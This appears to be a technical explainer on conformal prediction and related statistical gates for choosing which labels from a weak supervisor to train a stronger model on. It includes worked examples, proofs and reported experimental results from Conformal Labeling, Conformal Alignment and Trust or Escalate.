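# Statistical guarantees for deciding which labels from a weaker supervisor to train on

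## Weak supervisors, conformal prediction and what a guarantee says

Supervised learning trains a model to match answers, called labels, provided by a supervisor, which can be human annotators or another model. This works as long as the supervisor knows the answers. If the model being trained is more capable than its supervisor, some labels will be wrong and the supervisor can't tell which, so the model may learn the mistakes along with the task. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods from the late 1990s, offers a partial remedy. It uses a modest number of items with known answers to set a cut-off on how implausible a label may look. The cut-off comes with an error rate that holds however the labeller works. How useful that error rate is for choosing training data depends on exactly what it measures.

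### Training a strong model on weak labels

The best-known experimental version of this problem comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The team, at OpenAI, was concerned about a future in which people have to supervise models far more capable than themselves, for instance by judging a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. To study this with the models of 2023, they replaced the human with a small language model, the weak supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for a task and then had it label new items. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels, errors included. Finally, they trained the larger model on correct labels instead, to measure how well it can do the task with good supervision. They call this result the ceiling.

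The three results combine into one number, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% on a test, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the wrong labels did not lower its score.

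Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, all converted to two-way classification, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, and students recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% with a supervisor close to their own size. Students did worst at reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most worrying of the three because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align chatbots in practice.

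Burns and colleagues think a student can outdo its teacher because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only have to indicate which task to apply it to. But the same training also rewards the student for predicting what the supervisor would have answered. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the weak labels, the student would copy every error and recover none of the gap. The experiments showed signs of such copying. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On the language tasks, stopping the training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but nobody has those labels outside an experiment, so the method can't be used in practice. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median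 share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. No method that Burns and colleagues tried worked in every setting.

Later theory reaches a similar conclusion. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error, and finds that the main limits come from the weak model's quality and the training objective. One can therefore change either how the student trains or which labels it trains on.

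Changing the labels requires a gate, which is a rule that accepts or rejects a supervisor's label for training. The pool is the set of items waiting for labels, and the acceptance rate is the share of the pool that the gate accepts. A gate usually gives each label an uncertainty score, which is higher when the label seems less reliable, and accepts labels that score below a threshold. It is difficult to choose a threshold with a known error rate because a weak supervisor's mistakes depend on the item, and the supervisor may be confidently wrong about a whole class of items. Burns and colleagues consider such systematic errors much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

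### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version in common use, in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a short recipe. The recipe starts from a model that estimates the probability of each possible label, and these estimates may be very inaccurate.

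1. Choose a score s(x, y) for an item x paired with a candidate label y, higher when the two fit together less well. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Take n items that played no part in training the model and for which trusted labels exist: labels from an expert, a formal check or a later outcome. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of each item with its trusted label.
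3. Choose a target error rate α. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new item, collect every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q. This collection is the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.72, the prediction set for a new item contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. With three possible labels, the set contains two if the model gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and one if it gives them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

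The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Coverage is at least 1 − α, here 90%.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof counts ranks. Let S be the new item's score under its true label, which nobody knows yet. If nothing distinguishes the new item from the 99 calibration items, S is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means exactly when S ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100 scores. The set therefore contains the true label with probability 90/100.

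For general n, let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and let r be the rank of S among all n+1 scores, assuming no ties. If r ≤ k, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below S, so the k-th smallest lies above S and the set contains the true label. If r > k, at least k calibration scores lie below S, so the set misses the label. Since r is equally likely to be any value from 1 to n+1, coverage equals k/(n+1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise coverage.

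The formula includes the "+1" because the new score is ranked along with the calibration scores. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest calibration score, and coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest would give 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. A calibration set can also be too small to be useful. With eight items and the same α, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity and every prediction set contains every label.

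The argument depends on the claim that S is equally likely to take any rank, which exchangeability justifies. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so does sampling without replacement from a finite collection. Shuffling the pool and sending the first 99 items to an expert therefore ensures exchangeability.

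It is easy to lose, however. If the model trained on the calibration items, its scores there will tend to be too low, and S will tend to rank too high. The same happens if the expert can label only the easy items and the pool holds the hard ones. The condition also covers labels as well as items. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, point out that errors in the calibration labels invalidate the formal guarantee, since the calibration pairs then no longer follow the distribution of items with their true labels. (They go on to argue that coverage usually survives anyway.)

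### Distribution-free, and on average

Statisticians call this kind of result distribution-free. The proof needs no assumptions about the shape of the data or about the model, which may be inaccurate or overconfident. The inequality holds for every n, so the sample need not be large. This makes the result attractive for weak supervision, where nobody has a good theory of how the supervisor errs. The result still requires exchangeability and correct calibration labels.

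The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the prediction sets are large and uninformative. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of a score that is pure noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, large enough to include the true one 90% of the time.

Coverage is also an average over the calibration sets that one might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low, so coverage over all future items differs from 90%. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution. With n = 99 calibration items and α = 0.1, the distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky team could have 85% coverage without knowing it. With 1,000 calibration items, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. A stricter type of guarantee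 keeps the error rate at or below α for the calibration set at hand, except with a small probability δ, but it requires a more cautious threshold.

Coverage averages over items as well. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. With a weak supervisor, group B could be the items it systematically gets wrong. If the groups are known in advance, calibrating separately on each group restores 90% coverage within each. A distribution-free guarantee for every single item is impossible in general.

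### Why a prediction set is not yet a gate

A student trains on one label per item, while a prediction set may hold several labels or none. The obvious solution is to accept the supervisor's label only when it is the sole label in the prediction set. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one-label sets as often the most desirable outcome and offers a method that produces more of them at the same coverage. However, 90% coverage does not guarantee that 90% of the labels accepted this way are right.

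When a gate accepts only labels from one-label sets, more than 10% of the accepted labels can be wrong even with 90% coverage. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sets miss the true label and that 700 sets contain one label. The guarantee doesn't determine where the misses fall, so all 100 may be among the 700, and then 100/700 = 14.3% of the accepted labels are wrong. In general, the error rate among one-label sets can be as high as α, the miss rate the guarantee allows, divided by the acceptance rate. At 90% coverage, a third of the accepted labels could be wrong if the gate accepts 30% of the pool, and all of them could be wrong if it accepts 10%.

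For yes/no questions, this worst case is close to the normal one. A set that contains both answers cannot miss and an empty set always does, so all other misses come from one-label sets. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) shows that, for a version of the method whose miss rate is exactly α, the error rate among one-label sets equals (α − share of empty sets) / (share of one-label sets). If α is 10%, no sets are empty and 70% have one label, the error rate is 14.3%. The two shares are unknown beforehand and have to be estimated from counts. Burns and colleagues turned all their language datasets into two-way classification, so this formula would have applied to a one-label gate on their supervisors.

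A prediction set is empty when even the likeliest label fails the cut-off, which is common when the model is more accurate than the target requires. Empty sets account for some of the misses, so the accepted labels are wrong less often than α suggests. The 90% figure can therefore overstate or understate the accuracy of the labels used to train the student.

A guarantee about all items may not hold for items selected afterwards because their prediction sets look informative. Statisticians have developed corrections for this. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, control the expected share of selected sets that miss the true label. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, look for the best selection rule under such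 a guarantee. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims at coverage conditional on an item's being selected. When each selected set has one label, a miss is a wrong label, so controlling the expected share of misses controls the expected share of errors in the accepted data.

### Three error measures

A gate should control the accepted-label error rate, which is the number of wrong accepted labels divided by the number of accepted labels. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) call this the false labeling rate in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, and they bound its expected value. The rate counts as zero if the gate accepts nothing. A gate can therefore meet any target by accepting almost nothing, so they also report what share of the correct labels their method accepts.

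The finished dataset may contain more than the accepted labels, since rejected items can go to human annotators or to a stronger model. The dataset error rate is the share of wrong labels in the whole of it. With acceptance rate a, accepted-label error rate e, and an error rate h among the labels that experts give to the rejected items,

dataset error rate = a·e + (1 − a)·h

In the example with 700 accepted labels, the dataset error rate falls to 10% if experts label the other 300 items without mistakes, and to 11.5% if they mislabel 5% of them. If the developer discards the rejected items instead, only the accepted labels remain and the error rate is 14.3%.

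The table compares three ways the 100 misses among 1,000 items can be distributed. In each case, the gate accepts the one-label sets, and experts label the rest without error.

| Where the 100 misses fall | Coverage | Accepted-label error rate | Dataset error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 one-label sets, all misses among them | 90% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 700 one-label sets, all misses among sets with several labels | 90% | 0% | 0% |
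| 940 one-label sets with 40 misses, 60 empty sets | 90% | 4.3% | 4% |

Coverage is the same in every row, so coverage alone does not identify which row applies. A claim that a method "guarantees 90%" is therefore incomplete without the measure it refers to.

Researchers disagree about how far a guarantee on the right measure would solve the problem. Some hold that a small sample of trusted labels is enough to certify the supervisor's labels, using gates that directly control the error rate among accepted labels. Others accept imperfect calibration labels, because ordinary labelling noise makes the method more cautious and seldom makes it less safe. Sceptics reply that no certificate is possible where nobody can check the answers, because there is nothing to calibrate against. Others question the goal of certifying labels, since a strong student can learn from wrong labels and may gain more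 from informative labels than from certified ones. The rank argument assumes that the calibration labels do not share the supervisor's mistakes and that the calibration tasks resemble the ones the supervisor is labelling, and the dispute is largely about these two assumptions.

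## Certifying the accepted labels with a trusted sample

Suppose a developer draws a few hundred items at random from the pool and pays experts to label them. Comparing the experts' answers with the supervisor's shows which of the supervisor's labels on those items are wrong. On the most optimistic view, the developer can use these known errors to filter the supervisor's other labels so that the error rate among the accepted ones is, on average, at or below any target the developer chooses. This applies to any supervisor, though a worse one will have fewer labels accepted.

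Huang and colleagues make this claim for a method they call Conformal Labeling. The method grew out of work on screening drugs.

### From drug screening to model answers

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) studies how to shortlist candidates whose outcomes are unknown, such as molecules that may act against a disease, while keeping the expected share of false leads on the shortlist below a target. Choosing which labels a gate should accept is the same problem, with wrong labels in place of false leads.

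Jin and Candès first showed on real data how often one-label prediction sets can be wrong. They used a dataset of 41,127 molecules screened against HIV, of which about 3% were active, and shortlisted every molecule whose prediction set contained only the label "active". At 90% coverage, about 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive. At 99% coverage, more than 35% still were.

Their alternative runs a statistical test on each candidate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is inactive, and the p-value measures how unusual its score would be if that were true, so a small p-value is evidence that the candidate is active. With thousands of tests, some small p-values will occur by chance, so Jin and Candès set the cut-off with a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th smallest with the limit αj/m.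 It then finds the largest j for which the p-value is within the limit and accepts the first j candidates. The limit rises with j because a longer list can contain more false leads at the same rate. A cut-off of t lets through at most about mt false leads, so their share of the j accepted candidates is at most about mt/j, which is no more than α when t is no more than αj/m.

On the HIV data, with a target of 10%, the shortlists contained 9.6% false leads on average over 100 random splits. They included about 26 of some 8,000 molecules and only 8% of the active ones. Raising the target to 50% produced lists of about 240 molecules that included 41% of the active ones.

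The procedure's original proof assumed independent p-values. *Confidence on the Focal* points out that the p-values here depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set. Jin and Candès proved that the error control still holds. One version of their theorem covers sampling without replacement from a fixed collection, which is how a developer would draw a trusted sample from a pool.

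Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, applied the idea to model-generated text. They tested it on trivia questions answered by two 13-billion-parameter language models, OPT and LLaMA-2-chat, and on automatically written chest X-ray reports. Their method first trains a small predictor of whether an output is acceptable, using signals such as how closely 20 sampled answers to the same question agree. It then computes p-values from the predictions. The predictor must be trained on data separate from the calibration items, and in the main experiments it used 70% of the reference data. A few hundred reference items in total were enough for useful results. With a 5% target, the method accepted about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers and almost none of OPT's.

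Gui and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no trusted sample. They had each model estimate the probability that its answer was right, and accepted answers with an estimate of at least 1 − α. The models were overconfident, so the error rate exceeded the target, and the rule also accepted fewer of the correct answers. A trusted sample corrects for overconfidence, but only relative to the standard used to judge answers correct. For the X-ray reports, that standard was an automatic tool's comparison of the model's report with a radiologist's, and they warn that the tool's result can differ from a human reader's judgment.

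### The Conformal Labeling algorithm

Conformal Labeling replaces the trained predictor with a ready-made uncertainty score, such as 1 minus the probability that the supervisor gives to its own answer, and uses every trusted label for calibration. Let n be the number of calibration items, n₀ the number of those that the supervisor labelled wrongly, and m the number of pool items.

1. For each pool item, set up the null hypothesis "this label is wrong". Rejecting the hypothesis means accepting the label.
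2. Compare the label's uncertainty score with the scores of the n₀ known errors. If there are no ties, the p-value is (number of known errors with a lower score + U)/(n₀ + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. Where known errors have the same score as the label, U is multiplied by 1 plus their number.
3. Sort the p-values and compare the j-th smallest with the limit (αj/m) × (n+1)/(n₀+1).
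4. Find the largest j for which the p-value is within the limit, and accept the labels with the j smallest p-values.

A small p-value means the supervisor is more confident in this label than in almost all of its known errors. The correctly labelled calibration items affect the result only through the total n.

The p-values use the same rank argument as coverage, applied only to errors. A wrong pool label is one more error by the same supervisor on the same kind of item, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n₀ + 1 ranks when ordered with the scores of the n₀ known errors. Its p-value is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and falls below 0.05 with probability 5%.

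The factor (n+1)/(n₀+1) corrects for the supervisor's accuracy. The plain Benjamini-Hochberg limit is set for the case where all m labels are wrong. If only a share π₀ of them are wrong, a cut-off of t accepts about π₀mt wrong labels instead of mt, and the error rate is π₀α. For a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time, a 5% target would in effect become a 1% target, and the gate would reject many correct labels to meet it. Dividing the limit by π₀ would correct this, but π₀ isn't known exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from the calibration set as (n₀+1)/(n+1).

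### A worked example

For example, with 99 calibration items, 19 of them wrongly labelled, the estimated share of wrong labels is 20/100, so about 200 labels in a pool of 1,000 should be wrong. At a target of 5%, the plain limit is 0.05j/1,000 = 0.00005j. The correction multiplies this limit by 100/20 = 5, which gives 0.00025j.

Now suppose 600 pool items score below every known error. Each has a p-value of U/20, so the 600 p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and the j-th smallest is about 0.000083j. This is above the plain limit, so the plain rule accepts almost nothing. But it is well below the corrected limit, which reaches 0.15 at j = 600, so the corrected rule accepts at least those 600 labels.

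One can check the two verdicts by counting. A p-value cut-off of 0.05 accepts about 1 in 20 of the wrong labels. If 200 of the 1,000 pool labels are wrong, about 10 of them are accepted, which is 1.7% of the 600 accepted labels. The plain rule treats all 1,000 labels as wrong, which gives 50 out of 600, or 8.3%, and that is over the target.

The example also shows what happens when a supervisor is confidently wrong about a whole class of items. A random calibration sample will include some of these errors, with low scores. Suppose two of the 19 known errors score lower than all 600 items. The 600 p-values then lie between 0.10 and 0.15, and the gate still accepts the labels. If three known errors score that low, the p-values lie between 0.15 and 0.20, above the limit of 0.15, and the gate will typically accept none of the 600. Confident errors therefore reduce the number of labels the gate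 accepts, while the average error rate stays under control.

Apart from the random number U, the whole rule reduces to one inequality. If k known errors score below the threshold, the gate can accept a share a of the pool when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α·a

The left side estimates the share of all pool labels that are both wrong and below the threshold. With n = 99, α = 0.05 and a = 0.6, the right side is 0.03, so at most two known errors may score below the threshold. Since k can't be less than zero, the inequality also sets a minimum size for the trusted sample, and a small sample can be enough only for moderate error targets. Accepting half of the pool requires at least 199 trusted labels at a 1% error rate and at least 1,999 at a 0.1% error rate.

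### Why the bound holds

Huang and colleagues prove that, if calibration and pool items are independent draws from the same distribution,

expected accepted-label error rate ≤ [1 − (1 − π₀)ⁿ⁺¹]·α ≤ α

The proof has two steps. First, hold fixed the number n₀ of known errors and the number m₀ of wrong labels in the pool. A standard theorem states that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run at level q, keeps the expected error rate at or below q·m₀/m. The theorem allows dependent p-values as long as they tend to rise and fall together. A shared calibration set produces this kind of dependence. If the known errors happen to have unusually low scores, all the p-values go up. Here q is α(n+1)/(n₀+1), so the expected error rate is at most

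(m₀/m) × (n+1)/(n₀+1) × α

The second step averages this over m₀ and n₀, which are independent. The average of m₀/m is π₀, which leaves the average of π₀(n+1)/(n₀+1), where n₀ follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of k errors in n labels by π₀(n+1)/(k+1) gives the probability of k + 1 errors in n + 1 labels. Summing over k gives the probability of at least one error in n + 1 labels, which is 1 − (1 − π₀)ⁿ⁺¹.

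For the supervisor in the example, with π₀ = 0.2 and n = 99, that probability is within a billionth of 1, so the bound is almost exactly α. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the probability is 0.63, and a 5% target gives a bound of 3.2%.

Like the coverage guarantee, the bound holds for any supervisor, but the trusted labels must be correct and the calibration items must come from the same distribution as the pool. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) extends conformal selection to noisy reference answers.

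### How much of this is new

Leaving aside the random U, Conformal Alignment and Conformal Labeling accept the same labels when they use the same score and calibration set. Huang and colleagues therefore understate the older methods when they present the correction factor as new and argue that conformal selection and Conformal Alignment support only the plain procedure. Conformal Alignment, like Conformal Labeling, compares each output only with known failures that look at least as good, but it divides the count by n + 1 instead of n₀ + 1. Its p-value is therefore Conformal Labeling's multiplied by (n₀+1)/(n+1), and comparing this smaller p-value with the plain limit is equivalent to comparing the larger one with the corrected limit. In the worked example, Conformal Alignment would give each of the 600 items a p-value of 1/100, which is below the plain limit of 0.03 at j = 600, so it would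 accept them too.

The same algebra applies to the score that Jin and Candès recommend for yes/no outcomes. Their appendix describes a variant that divides by n₀ + 1 and uses the plain limit, and they too found that it misses more of the good candidates. Huang and colleagues use this variant as the "plain" baseline in their comparisons. The large gains they report over it therefore show how much is lost by ignoring the supervisor's accuracy, and are little evidence of progress since 2022.

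Conformal Labeling uses a ready-made score, so it needs no trusted labels to train a predictor. Huang and colleagues prove that, as the calibration set and the pool grow, no other cut-off on the same p-values accepts more of the correct labels at the same error rate.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets covering image classification, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, with openly available models as supervisors. For images and multiple-choice questions, they drew 1,000 calibration items at random, set a target of 10% and applied the gate to the remaining items. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they used 300 for calibration and 200 as the pool, with a target of 5%. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times and averaged the results.

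| Dataset and supervisor | Target | Wrong before the gate | Wrong among accepted | Acceptance rate | Share of correct labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 10% | 26.71% | 9.82% | 64.60% | 79.44% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 10% | 40.35% | 9.82% | 29.94% | 45.13% |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40.35% | 9.94% | 21.14% | 31.79% |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 28.90% | 9.91% | 55.19% | 69.96% |
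| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 5% | 6.60% | 4.91% | 93.10% | 94.75% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.20% | 4.73% | 94.86% | 95.27% |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.20% | 4.83% | 47.56% | 47.82% |

The average error rate is just under the target in every row, as the theorem predicts. The plain rule is much stricter than it needs to be. For ResNet-34, an image classifier, the rule's theoretical error rate is at most 26.71% of 10%, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues measured 2.60%, and the rule accepted only 45% of the correct labels instead of 79%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH-500, it accepted 0.1% of the correct labels.

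The third row is closest to the weak-supervisor problem. Llama-3.1-8B gets two in five of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA wrong, but 90% of the answers the gate accepts are correct. However, out of every 1,000 labels, the gate accepts only about 190 correct ones along with 21 wrong ones, and rejects more than 400 correct ones. The MATH-500 results look better mainly because those supervisors were wrong on only 5% to 7% of the problems to begin with, so the gate had little to remove.

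A developer could also raise the threshold until the error rate among the accepted calibration items reaches the target. On ImageNet with ResNet-34 and a 10% target, Huang and colleagues found that this shortcut accepted 75.90% of the correct labels with an error rate of 9.65%, while Conformal Labeling accepted 79.91% with an error rate of 9.97%. The shortcut did worse with DeepSeek's model on 721 difficult mathematics problems. Its error rate was 5.95%, above the 5% target, and it accepted only 9% of the correct labels, compared with 51% for Conformal Labeling. With plenty of calibration data, then, the main advantage of Conformal Labeling over the shortcut is its guarantee.

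### The score decides how much the gate accepts

In the table, CLIP on ImageNet and Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA are wrong equally often, but at the same target the gate accepts 30% of CLIP's labels and 21% of Llama's. The three supervisors on MATH-500 also have similar error rates, but the gate accepts only half as many labels from DeepSeek's model as from the other two. Acceptance rates differ because the uncertainty score separates correct labels from wrong ones better for some supervisors than for others.

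The guarantee holds for any fixed score that the developer chose without looking at the calibration labels, because a wrong label's p-value is uniform whatever the score is. A good score gives correct labels p-values close to zero, so many fall within the limit. If the score is pure noise, the p-values of correct labels are uniform too, and the j-th smallest p-value is about j/m. Unless the supervisor's error rate is already within the target, this exceeds the limit and the gate accepts almost nothing.

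Huang and colleagues compared scores on ImageNet with ResNet-34. With a 10% error target, the gate accepted 80% of the correct labels when the score was 1 minus the model's highest probability, and 51% when it was an "energy" score, which combines the model's raw outputs for all the classes. With a 5% target, it accepted 64% and 12%, respectively. The error rate was below the target in all four cases.

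They also prove that, for large samples, the best score is the true probability that the label is wrong, given the item. Accepting labels in order from least to most likely to be wrong fits the most labels into the error budget. This probability is unknown, and a model's own confidence may be a poor estimate of it. For mathematics, a better estimate comes from sampling several answers and measuring how many agree with the most common one. On the difficult mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a target of 2.5%, using this estimate raised the share of correct labels that were accepted from 27% to 95%. Part of the gain came from better labels, since the error rate before the gate also fell, from 8.87% to 6.24%.

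The guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the weak supervisor's confidence separates its correct labels from its wrong ones. If it is equally confident in both, a trusted sample will reveal the problem but can't be used to sort the labels.

### An average over runs

Like the coverage guarantee, the theorem bounds an average, here the average error rate across the calibration sets and pools that the developer might have drawn. Huang and colleagues measured how far single runs depart from the average, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen3-32B as the supervisor and a target error rate of 10%. With 1,000 calibration items, the error rate exceeded 10% in 48% of the runs and exceeded 11.4% in a tenth of them. With 100 items, it exceeded 10% in 46% of the runs and exceeded 13.9% in a tenth of them. With ten items, those figures were 42% and 21.4%.

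A larger calibration set therefore makes runs miss the target by less, but not less often. This is expected when a method's average error rate is just below α, because the error rates of single runs then fall on both sides of α. An error rate of 11% instead of 10% will rarely harm a training set, but someone who has to promise a maximum error rate for one particular dataset needs a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, which Conformal Labeling does not offer. As with coverage, the error rate within one subject can be above the target.

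### Few or no known errors

The p-values come from comparing new labels with known errors, so they are coarse when few errors are known. Huang and colleagues varied the number of known errors and found that with ten, both the error rate and the share of correct labels accepted changed a good deal from run to run. With 50, they were much more stable. Collecting 50 errors takes a larger trusted sample when the supervisor is more accurate. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the sample needs about 1,000 items.

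If the supervisor makes few enough errors on the calibration set, the gate accepts the entire pool regardless of the scores. This happens when the corrected limit for the last item in the pool, α(n+1)/(n₀+1), is at least 1, because no p-value is greater than 1. With 99 calibration items and a 5% target, four errors or fewer are enough. A supervisor that is wrong 10% of the time will make that few in about one calibration set in 40, and the gate will then accept all of its labels, 10% of them wrong. The theorem permits this because lower error rates in other runs offset it. On MATH-500, with 300 calibration items, the gate accepts everything if it finds 14 errors or fewer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking makes between 15 and 16 on average, so many of its runs probably involved no filtering.

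With no known errors, every p-value is the random number U. If the calibration set is too small for the gate to accept the whole pool, the gate can only pick labels at random. Huang and colleagues tested this case on 164 programming tasks, with a target of 1% and a DeepSeek model that solved all but one of the tasks (99.39%). They looked only at runs where the calibration set did not include that one failure. The gate accepted 2% of the correct labels with 50 calibration items and 42% with 90. With 100 items it accepted all of them, because n + 1 then exceeds 1/α = 100.

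In those last runs the error rate was 1.56%, above the 1% target, because the one failure was among the 64 tasks left in the pool. Random splitting puts the failure in the pool in 64 out of 164 cases. In the rest it falls in the calibration set, and the pool has no wrong labels to accept. Averaged over all splits, the error rate is 0.61%, within the guarantee. A developer who finds no errors in a trusted sample of this size would accept every label and, in this example, exceed the target every time.

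## Guarantees for a single run and for a whole dataset

A developer usually builds a training set once, so Conformal Labeling's control of the average error rate across runs may not be enough. Other methods keep the error rate in a single run at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, no more than one run in 20 should exceed α. These methods need more trusted labels. Some bound the dataset error rate instead of the accepted-label error rate, so a dataset can meet a 5% target even when far more than 5% of the supervisor's labels in it are wrong.

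### An upper bound on the error rate

Suppose a developer fixes a gate's threshold in advance, the gate accepts 100 calibration items, and the trusted labels show that the supervisor got two of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true error rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited supply of such items, may be higher. If the true rate were 10%, only about one sample in 500 would contain two errors or fewer. If it were 6.2%, about one in 20 would. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 6.2%.

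In general, if k of the m accepted calibration items have wrong labels, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of m. The left side is the probability of k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. The formula needs no approximation, so it works for small samples too. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used it to build a gate, with a method they call selection with guaranteed risk.

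The developer doesn't know the right threshold in advance, so they have to try several. Each bound has a probability of up to δ of being too low, so someone who computes hundreds of bounds and uses the most favourable one can exceed the target with probability greater than δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of attempts with a binary search. They sort the calibration items by confidence and first test the threshold that accepts the more confident half. If the bound is below α they try a looser threshold, otherwise a stricter one, and each step halves the remaining range. With 500 items this takes nine tests, and they allow each test a failure probability of δ/9 so that the total is at most δ. Their proof treats the nine thresholds as fixed in advance, but each one after the first depends on the results of earlier tests, so dividing by nine does not fully account for how they were chosen.

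They tested the method on image classifiers with δ = 0.001. Their best-known result is a guaranteed error rate of 2% on ImageNet with almost 60% of the images accepted, but it counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five likeliest. A student trains on one class per image. When only the likeliest class counts, the same model, ResNet-50, had 26% of its labels accepted at a 2% target and 49% at a 5% target. The error rate on held-out images stayed below the computed bound in every test, but the calibration sets were large, with about 25,000 labelled images for ImageNet.

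### The price of a strict target

A developer can calculate the smallest useful sample size before collecting any labels. If the accepted calibration items contain no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ. For 95% confidence, m must be at least about 3/α. The table gives the exact minimum m for zero, one and two errors.

| Target error rate | Accepted items needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
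|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Only accepted items count toward the sample, but experts also have to label calibration items that the gate turns out to reject. If the gate accepts 40% of the pool, getting 2,995 accepted items requires about 7,500 trusted labels. An expert who needs an hour per item would spend nearly four working years on them. A better supervisor or uncertainty score can't reduce the 2,995 accepted items required, because even if every label is correct, a smaller sample can't rule out an error rate above 0.1%.

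By comparison, Conformal Labeling needs about 1/α accepted items when it finds no errors, so the guarantee for a single run needs about three times as many at 95% confidence. Testing several thresholds requires more items. With δ divided among nine tests, the 59 items in the first row become 102.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tests thresholds in a fixed order, which avoids dividing δ among them. Its supervisors are language models that judge which of two texts is better, and a judgment counts as wrong if it differs from what most human annotators chose. This task is close to reward modelling, on which the student models in Burns et al. recovered the least.

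The procedure starts with a strict threshold and computes the exact binomial bound for the verdicts that threshold accepts. If the bound is at most α, it tries a slightly looser threshold. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds α and uses the last one that passed.

This works because the procedure can end at a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The looser thresholds after it add no further risk, because the procedure reaches them only if that one passes. A practical drawback of this order is that a very strict threshold accepts few calibration items, and a handful fails the test even if it contains no errors. With α = δ = 0.1, the first threshold has to accept at least 22 items, or the procedure stops immediately.

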